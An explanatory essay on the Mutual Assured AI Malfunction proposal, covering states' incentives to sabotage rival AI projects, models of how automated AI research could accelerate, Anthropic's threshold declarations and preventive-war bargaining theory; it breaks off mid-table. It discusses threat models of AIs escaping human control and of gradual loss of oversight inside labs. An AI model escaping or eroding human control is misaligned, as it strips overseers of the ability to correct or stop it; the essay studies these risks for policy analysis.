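# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring automated AI research by threat of sabotage, and what happens if the danger rises gradually

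## The proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Its backers hope that governments would not try to gain dominance through AI if they expected rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. The threatened sabotage ranges from covert interference with computer systems to strikes on datacenters, and any such act is called a "maiming attack".

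The paper was partly a response to a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans across cognitive work. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks objected that China had come too close for anyone to count on a large American lead. He also said the project could not stay secret, because satellites would spot the datacenter and people would notice that several hundred researchers were missing.

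Superintelligence is AI more advanced than AGI and vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and AI research. A state that had it alone might gain what Hendrycks calls a strategic monopoly, which is power that no other state could resist. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses an older term for nearly the same thing, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means an advantage large enough for complete world domination.

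Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop powerful AI systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed definitions of the term in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Some, like the one in the International AI Safety Report, require that there be no clear path back to control, while the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for the possibility of recovery. A red line is a limit meant to trigger a response if crossed. It may be announced publicly or only understood between governments.

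### Why a rival would intervene

Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence and another is behind. If the leader keeps control of the system, it can use the system for military research. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that can find nuclear submarines in the ocean and missile defences that could weaken a retaliatory strike. The trailing state would then be at the leader's mercy, and no promise of restraint could reassure it, because nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. If the leader loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the leader's allies. The trailing state therefore has reason to stop the project even if it doesn't know which of these will happen.

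Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, that a rival state also has the means to sabotage a dangerous AI project. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader who foresees this has little to gain by starting such a project.

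Let *p* be the trailing state's estimate of the chance that the leader loses control of its AI, *L* the harm the trailing state would then suffer, and *D* the harm of domination by a leader who keeps control. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage averts both, and *W* the expected harm from the sabotage, including the risk of war. Sabotage is worthwhile when *q*(*pL* + (1 − *p*)*D*) is greater than *W*. If *L* and *D* are both about as bad as the destruction of the state, *p* makes little difference, so Hendrycks and his co-authors need not settle how hard superintelligence would be to control. Their argument does require *D* and *q* to be high and *W* to be bearable, and critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

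### Three premises and their odds

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the argument into three premises and estimated the probability of each in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Delaney assumes the United States is ahead and China is behind, but the same reasoning would apply if their positions were reversed.

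The proposal requires the trailing state to expect disempowerment. For China, Delaney takes this to mean the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of great-power status, and puts the chance that China would expect it at about 70 percent if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Chinese intelligence services will watch American AI closely, and a takeoff lasting months or years would give them time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that large language models lead to superintelligence. Nuclear weapons may also survive a rival's superintelligence, since a state can cut its launch systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick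 to strike even if the fear were unfounded. The premise concerns what leaders believe, so a sound technical case that nuclear deterrence would survive counts against it only if they accept that case.

The argument also requires that China attack if it has that expectation. Delaney gives this a probability of about 60 percent, counting it as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. States will run large risks to preserve their sovereignty, but an attack on American soil could bring fierce retaliation, and China may prefer to stay close behind the United States or steal its models. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". They think leaders might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and that this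 is especially likely if a rival's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress.

The United States must then back down rather than risk a world war, and Delaney also puts the chance that it would back down at about 60 percent. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about world dominance, and China might agree to restrain its own projects in exchange. But the US government could think the threats are a bluff, or decide that backing down would look weak.

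Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, so Delaney expects these dynamics to slow AI development by six months or more with a probability of about a quarter. Even someone certain that China will expect disempowerment would get only 36 percent, because the other two probabilities are 0.6 each. The six-month test also fits deterrence awkwardly, since deterrence is most successful when no attack happens. Delaney notes that the United States might never visibly race if it expected to be the one to back down, but that outcome would fail the attack premise as worded. The 25 percent is therefore better read as the probability of a confrontation that ends in restraint than as the probability that deterrence works in general.

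### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney's figure applies to what he calls descriptive MAIM, the claim that states will behave this way. Normative MAIM is the claim that governments should establish the regime and keep it stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains both claims, and its early critics complained that they could not tell which one it defended.

Hendrycks said in the interview that the proposal described where the world might be later, not what Chinese officials were saying at the time. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also thought policymakers would probably dismiss the prospect as science fiction because concrete evidence was lacking.

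The recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) with and without extra time, and how a future shared between China and the United States compares with one that the United States dominates. Delaney shows that the practical advice also depends on the answers. Someone who favours the regime should want datacenters in remote places, where sabotage kills fewer people, and security loose enough that rivals can see what is happening inside. Someone who would rather see the United States race should want hardened sites, training spread over many locations and a public commitment to severe retaliation.

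Hendrycks and Khoja defend the recommendation with the forecast that states will be tempted to sabotage superintelligence projects whatever anyone advises. They argue that agreed limits, inspections and a ladder of graduated responses can therefore only make an existing danger more orderly. This is persuasive to the extent that the forecast is right. If the trailing state would otherwise have done nothing, urging it to prepare sabotage adds a risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja intend the regime only to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

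### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither dares to launch one. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists seven conditions that make MAD stable and examines how well sabotage of AI projects meets each one.

| Condition that nuclear deterrence meets | Wildeford and Delaney on AI sabotage |
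|---|---|
| A clear red line: a launch is unmistakable | Absent; a state can approach superintelligence in small steps |
| The target sees the attack coming | Absent; developers may hide or disperse datacenters, and outsiders may misjudge a system's abilities |
| The target knows who attacked | Absent; an AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain |
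| Retaliation very probably succeeds | Uncertain; developers can rebuild or move training elsewhere |
| States rarely lose control of the weapons | Uncertain; advanced AI may escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Absent so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these objections apply the wrong standard. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical". Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemption. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project because the project itself looks like an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. This doesn't require a second-strike force. They say it doesn't require attribution either, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whether or not its owners can tell who would be responsible.

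The reply succeeds on second strikes, because sabotaging another country's datacenter does not protect one's own from sabotage. It is only half right on attribution. The prospect of anonymous sabotage may well deter a government from investing, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to warn the target that it has gone too far, and a government cannot negotiate with an attacker it cannot identify. Wildeford and Delaney's worry about losing control supports the proposal, at least on motive, because that danger is one of the two reasons a rival has to intervene.

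Preemption makes the missing red line and the poor visibility matter more. A nuclear power can wait for a launch, which is a clear event. A state practising preemption has to act on a judgement about a project that has not yet hurt anyone, and the state leading in AI has to guess in advance what that judgement will be. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence tolerates vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. The example is fair, but a collapsed power grid is easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project.

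### Sudden danger and gradual danger

Whether AI development offers a recognisable event of that kind depends on how the danger rises. It could stay low until an identifiable threshold and be high afterwards, or it could rise smoothly with no point standing out. Hendrycks and Khoja lean towards a threshold. Their main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, which they think might soon lead to an overwhelming advantage or a disastrous loss of control. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that the danger will rise gradually. Abecassis expects that the speedup AI models give to researchers "will increase smoothly over time", which would let a state advance in small steps without ever clearly crossing a line.

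"Danger" here covers three quantities that don't necessarily change together. One is AI capability, or how much the systems can do. It has mostly increased steadily, and Delaney would be surprised by a sudden jump from an algorithmic breakthrough but considers one possible.

Another is the chance of losing control, which depends on both how capable the systems are and how much authority people give them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from a gradual accumulation of threats and vulnerabilities that ends abruptly at a trigger point. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible route. As AI agents prove useful, their operators check the output less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. People can lose authority this way even if the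 systems become no more capable. A reckless decision to let AIs design their successors unsupervised could also suddenly raise the chance of losing control.

The last quantity is the capability gap, the difference between two states' AI at a given moment. In Delaney's view, this gap determines whether China faces disempowerment, and there is no discrete threshold that would give supremacy to whoever reached it a week early. The capability gap differs from the leader's head start in time. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind, which at a steady pace is six months' worth of research. If AI research became ten times faster in both countries, and China still followed the same path six months later, the gap would grow to five years' worth of research at the old pace. Research could reach that speed without any sudden jump, and the gap would then widen smoothly,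 though perhaps very fast.

One reason for sabotage is fear of domination, which grows with the capability gap between states. A trailing state can reduce this fear by catching up or by stealing the leader's model. The other reason is fear that a system will escape control, which would remain even if the states were equally capable. Stealing the model would close the gap but leave two governments running the dangerous system instead of one.

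## Whether fully automated AI research has a definite starting point

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research, from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. The older phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggested a single AI editing itself. In an intelligence recursion, a population of AIs designs the next generation, which then designs the one after it.

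Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of it, they would on paper do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't count on a gain near a millionfold, but they point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They expect that people who started a recursion at full speed would most likely lose control of it, and that a milder one could still put a state well ahead of its rivals.

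Soon after the paper appeared, Hendrycks described a recursion more concretely in a post on X, which MIRI quotes. He wrote that it would involve thousands of AIs and "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". A government can use a recursion as a red line only if it can tell which projects have begun one. AI already does part of the research at leading laboratories, so the government would have to distinguish partly automated research from fully automated research.

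### What the last share of human work is worth

Suppose a research project would take people one year. AI does a share *f* of the work at *s* times human speed, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The people need 1 − *f* years and the AI needs *f*/*s* years. If the tasks follow one another, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. With *s* = 100, as in the paper's illustration, research goes about 2 times faster when AI does half of the work, 9 times faster at 90 percent, 50 times faster at 99 percent and 100 times faster at 100 percent.

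The speedup rises continuously as more of the work is automated, but very steeply near full automation. Going from 50 to 51 percent automation adds about 0.04 to the speedup, while going from 99 to 100 percent adds 50. When AI does 99 percent of the work, the last 1 percent still takes half of the total time because people work so much more slowly than AI.

A larger *s* brings the curve closer to a jump. If AI worked a million times faster than people, 99.9 percent automation would give a speedup of about 1,000, and full automation would give a speedup of a million. One person who insisted on checking a thousandth of the work would therefore limit the project to about a thousandth of its possible speed. A developer in a race would be under great pressure to remove that person, and the removal would happen on a definite date.

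But the paper's example of a dangerous pace is a tenfold speedup. With *s* = 100, a project reaches that pace when AI does about 91 percent of the work. People would still do the other 9 percent, so by the paper's definition recursion would not have begun.

### Compute and slow experiments

The formula counts labour as the only input to research. Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas, and some experiments, such as a three-month training run, take a fixed time however fast the researchers think.

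Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) in a personal capacity. It accounts for the need for compute using a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Under this assumption, the pace at which researchers find better algorithms rises with the square root of their labour. The right-hand column here shows the square root of the formula's results for *s* = 100.

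| Share of research work that AI does | Speedup if labour is the only input | Speedup if compute matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 50 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 |

Compute limits make the final jump in research speed smaller. The last percentage point of automation doubles the speed of research in the middle column and raises it by about 40 percent in the right-hand one. Compute limits also delay the tenfold speedup until AI does everything. This slightly helps both sides of the argument, because the final step is less abrupt, but a project would have to come much closer to full automation before it reached the pace that worries Hendrycks.

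The formula also assumes that each discovery needs the same mix of coding, reading and judgement as before. In practice, people change how they work when one task becomes much easier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. If coding had taken half of their time and the mix of tasks had stayed the same, they could have used at most twice as much code. Either they are using code in place of other effort, for instance by testing more ideas, or much of the extra code is worth little.

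A July analysis by METR (2026) assumes the new code is as good as the old. If half of research time went on coding before AI, then under a Cobb-Douglas model, eight times the code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the research output per person. The other standard models in the analysis also give more than 2 times. Its author, Thomas Kwa, describes the assumptions and conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. The assumption about code quality is the weak point, since a researcher who can produce code with almost no effort has less reason to produce only code that matters.

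### When automated research accelerates itself

Faster research does not necessarily keep accelerating. If AIs took over all research at ten times the human pace and never improved, progress would be very fast at first, then slow as the easy discoveries ran out. Research can accelerate itself only if its discoveries improve the AI researchers quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty.

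Suppose a round of discoveries doubles the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips can do twice as much AI research labour. Let *g* be the factor by which this extra labour speeds up research, and *h* the factor by which the next doubling is harder than the last. The next doubling then takes *h*/*g* times as long. If *g* is greater than *h*, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *h* is greater, progress slows, though it may stay well above the human pace for years.

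With full automation and no compute limits, *g* is 2. Cotra's equal weighting of labour and compute lowers it to about 1.4. If the first doubling takes six months and *g* is 1.4, ten doublings would take about 32 months with *h* at 1.2, but more than nine years with *h* at 1.6. A modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find therefore determines whether progress explodes or plateaus.

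The speedup formula shows how much human involvement dampens this feedback. When AI does 90 percent of the work at 100 times human pace, doubling the AI's speed makes research only 4 percent faster, because the project spends nearly all its time waiting for people. The gain is about 33 percent when AI does 99 percent of the work, and 100 percent when it does all of it. These gains correspond to *g* values of 1.04, 1.33 and 2, before any allowance for compute. Feedback that would run away under full automation could therefore stay fairly moderate while people still do a small share of the work.

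I think the best defense of a definite threshold is that self-acceleration depends on the last few percent of automation far more than the present speed of research does.

Even so, *g* rises continuously, and as AI improves it also takes over more of the research, which creates some feedback while people are still involved.

The closest outside look at these quantities is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The published material counts against an early plateau. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that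 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding doesn't estimate *g* or *h*, and a year is a short time for diminishing returns to appear.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

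The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

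Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. With labour and compute weighted equally, that takes 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Cotra's guess is about 10, because ideas will also have become harder to find during months of faster progress. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, the range of 4 to 9 would shrink to roughly 3 to 5.

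Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Experiments, in contrast, can underestimate the speedup. When METR (2026) updated its study of software developers in February, it said its estimate of their productivity gains was probably too low because the sample was missing tasks and developers that stood to gain most from AI.

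If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, the simple formula implies that AI is doing at least 90 percent of what researchers used to do. If people still did more than a tenth of it, no AI could be fast enough to reach that figure. Yet Anthropic was not running a recursion. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. METR (2026) tested its successor, Mythos 5.2, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

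So the pace of progress roughly doubled while people still did the most important work. In the May review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. Forecasters also underestimated the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

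Mowshowitz also points out that the trend looks different depending on which models are counted. Someone who counts only released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but when internal models are included, the rate itself has increased. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Even on that fast schedule, people's share of the work would shrink over many months.

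### How Anthropic declared its threshold crossed

AI companies have had to set their own thresholds for automated research, and Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to say when a project has crossed one. Semafor reported that the company's safety policy used to have a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic has since adopted more flexible responses, partly because competitors had made no such commitment.

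Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can now meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its baseline pace, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

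Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't, so people with access to the same internal data disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed.

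The declaration came a few months later in documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

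Zinner observes that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic made a forecast. It had seen no particular event on November 10, and it went further than saying it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, which is a more cautious basis for declaring a threshold met. It did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

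It makes sense to let forecasts count, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waits for them will act late. But if a company can meet a threshold by expecting an acceleration, there is no clear date when the threshold is crossed, and a foreign government would have even less evidence to judge by than Anthropic did.

This does not settle whether an intelligence recursion has a definite starting point, because Anthropic's test of pace applies much earlier in the process. The pace could double while people still directed every project. The test of replacing all human researchers comes closer, but it also concerns what a model could do. A company might have such a model and keep people in charge, whereas a recursion begins only when a developer lets the AIs work without them.

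### A recognisable condition with a blurred beginning

Delaney regards recursive self-improvement as a poor red line because it is "quite fuzzy and continuous". MIRI adds that a developer can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. The step from acceptable autonomous software development to recursive self-improvement may be short. An ordinary commercial improvement can therefore bring a project closer to the line even if the developer's stated aims stay the same.

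Hendrycks and Khoja start from the extreme case, arguing that disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation with full autonomy. They don't need to say exactly what percentage of automation makes a project dangerous, as long as they can recognise a project that is far past that point. Full autonomy could even begin on a particular day, if a laboratory chose to let its models design their successors unsupervised.

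That is a fair defence of the trigger, but it depends on more than whether the research is fully automated. A few AIs improving a small model on a handful of chips might be fully autonomous and harmless, so the number of AIs matters too. A laboratory could also run a huge number of AIs and keep one employee to approve each new model. Hendrycks and Khoja describe human oversight during a recursion as "minimal", which leaves room for that employee. The number of AIs, the share of the work they do and the authority people keep can all change by degrees.

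Governments could therefore agree that AI research was fully automated if they saw an extreme case, but there is no definite moment when it becomes so unless a developer removes people all at once. MIRI also objects that waiting for the extreme case means reacting about as late as anyone could. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Their answer is stronger if strict compute limits slow the final stage, and weaker if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

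### Losing control without a recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how control could pass to AIs gradually, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", even without automated AI research. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that accept it. Once AI manages operations, people need still more AI to keep up with the pace, and they lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, switching the systems off would deprive people of their livelihoods and leave a modern army outmatched.

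A red line at automated AI research would miss this process. Banks, supply chain managers and armed forces could hand over their decisions to AI while human researchers still designed every new model. A rival would have no single project to sabotage, and would probably face the same competitive pressure at home. The more a society came to depend on AI, the more an attack on its datacenters would harm ordinary people, so sabotage would become harder to justify as the danger grew.

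Human control can also erode inside an AI laboratory, which directly affects the trigger for sabotage. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude accelerates its work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes" that people may then find difficult to understand and control. Its researchers could keep the formal right to approve each new model long after they stopped understanding what they were approving. A project could therefore become fully autonomous in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

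## When a rival would strike, if power and danger shift suddenly or gradually

A government that can recognise a dangerous AI project still has to decide when to attack it. An early attack risks retaliation over a project that might never have done any harm, but if the government waits too long, its rival may become too strong to stop. The preventive window is the period in which attacking a rising rival would still work and seems better than waiting. Political scientists studied such windows long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and their models show why the speed of a shift in power matters.

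### Why promises fail when power is shifting

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some division of the disputed goods that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is private information, since each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and gains by exaggerating them. The other part is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides, but one will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

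Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A rising state would promise to treat its rival well later in exchange for being left alone now, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power, and they could not have relied on a Russian promise not to exploit that power in the Balkans.

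A two-period model shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, and *d* is the weight they give to the second period relative to the first. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ if it fought now and *p*₂ if it fought later. It loses *c* by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. Attacking now is therefore worth (1 + *d*)*p*₁ − *c*.

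If the declining state waits, the most it can receive in the first period is the whole 1. In the second period the rising state will offer only what its rival could get by fighting at that point, which is *p*₂ − *c*. The declining state will attack, whatever the rising state offers now, when

(1 + *d*)*p*₁ − *c* > 1 + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*)

With *d* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *p*₁ = 0.8, attacking is worth 1.5 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.2, waiting is worth at most 1.1 and war is unavoidable. If its chance will fall only to 0.7, waiting can be worth up to 1.6, and the rising state can keep the peace by giving up nine-tenths of the first period's stakes. War becomes unavoidable when the chance will fall below 0.6. In the model, the rising state has all the bargaining power in the second period. If the declining state could claim some of the gains from avoiding war, it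 would tolerate a somewhat larger fall.

When *d* = 1, the cost of war cancels out and the condition becomes *p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1 − *p*₁. Only a state with a better than even chance of winning now can meet it. This fits poorly with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the expected attacker is already behind in AI. But "winning" might only mean spoiling a training run, which a weaker state could do. The second period might also represent the whole future after superintelligence, and so deserve much more weight than the first. With *d* = 4 and the same cost of war, a state with an even chance now would attack if it expected that chance to fall below 0.45.

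Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, considers the commitment problem especially severe for superintelligence. Delaney thinks a state that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody could then enforce the treaties that state had signed. If the state could guarantee to share the benefits, Delaney thinks its rivals would do far better to accept its superintelligence than to risk nuclear war. Delaney suggests looking for ways to make such guarantees believable, such as reliable lie detection or an AI that would refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. Fearon describes an older remedy, in which European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. This reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

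A commenter on Delaney's essay put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, because even a superintelligence would find it very hard to disable a nuclear arsenal reliably. Fearon similarly argues, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that AGI will not give a state a dependable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker cannot rehearse the operation in the real world. If he is right, a rival's lead in AI hardly changes a nuclear power's chance of surviving as a state, so under his own model the nuclear power has much less reason to start a war.

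### When a decline comes in small steps

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) extends the argument to many periods. A rising state can credibly promise its rival everything in the present period, plus whatever part of the future it could not take by force. Powell shows that war is unavoidable if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, the value the two states save by not fighting.

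Suppose war would destroy a fraction *f* of everything at stake, and both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present. In Powell's model, a single permanent shift in power leads to war if it lowers the declining state's chance of winning by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, that threshold is 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The model therefore does not easily explain a devastating war over AI. Covert sabotage destroys far less and could be worthwhile for a much smaller shift, but it also achieves less than victory in a war if the leader can rebuild.

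Gradual change can still lead to war, even if a large decline is split into steps that are each too small to meet the condition. The condition identifies cases where war is unavoidable, but peace can fail in other cases too. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5 for good, and war would destroy a fifth of the stakes. Neither fall exceeds 25 points, so neither meets the condition. But a far-sighted government would see that war now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the stakes. The rising state will eventually be able to take 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by force, so it cannot credibly promise its rival more than 0.6. The declining state therefore does better to attack at the start.

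A gradual decline in power makes peace easier if it is slow enough for concessions along the way to be worth something, or if governments do not look far ahead. A shift over two or three years of AI research might be too quick for those concessions to matter, even if no single month brings a large change.

The outcome is different when the rising state controls how much it gains at each step. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain over territory, where holding more territory improves a state's odds in war. In each round, one state proposes a border, and the other accepts it or fights. If small gains in territory bring only small gains in military strength, war never happens in the model. The state making demands always asks for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between yielding and fighting, so the rival yields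 even though it knows more demands will follow.

Fearon calls this "salami tactics". If extra territory improves the military odds enough, the side that starts out weaker can lose everything, or almost everything, without ever being better off fighting. If extra territory matters less, the demands stop at a stable division. War requires a jump in the odds, for example when an army gains a mountain pass. Powell found that if fighting destroys a substantial share of the stakes, the jump must be fairly large to cause war.

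By analogy, a government leading in AI could become dominant by advancing just slowly enough that its rival never preferred to strike. It would need to control the pace of its research and know how much its rival would tolerate. The advancing state in Fearon's model can do both, and it takes smaller steps the more the states care about the future. AI companies competing with one another, however, have commercial reasons to take larger steps. Unlike in the model, the rival also has no proposal to accept or refuse, because the research goes ahead without its consent.

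Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If holding off a rival year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat, a state may attack even though it could have deterred the rival indefinitely. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his Secretary of State that if the United States had to maintain its deterrent forever, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A long AI race could create similar pressure if keeping up took a growing share of a country's income.

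### Loss of control as a hazard

The bargaining models concern power that a government might use against its rival. Loss of control has to be treated separately, because a leader who sincerely promises never to dominate anyone could still release an AI system that nobody can stop. This risk is easier to think of as a hazard, meaning the chance that a disaster happens in a given month if it has not happened already.

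The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the trailing state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and sabotage would remove the risk of one for the next six months. Striking would lose the trailing state 2, 5 or 8 units, including losses from any retaliation, and the leading state does not know which.

If the hazard jumps from 0 to 2 percent a month, sabotage removes six months at 2 percent, or 12 percent. The expected saving is 12, more than any of the three costs. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1 percent in the first month and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month, sabotage at the start of month *m* saves 0.6*m* + 1.5.

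| Cost of striking | If the hazard jumps to 2 percent a month | If the hazard rises by 0.1 points each month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Strikes at the jump | Strikes in month 1, when the saving is 2.1 |
| 5 | Strikes at the jump | Strikes in month 6, when the saving is 5.1 |
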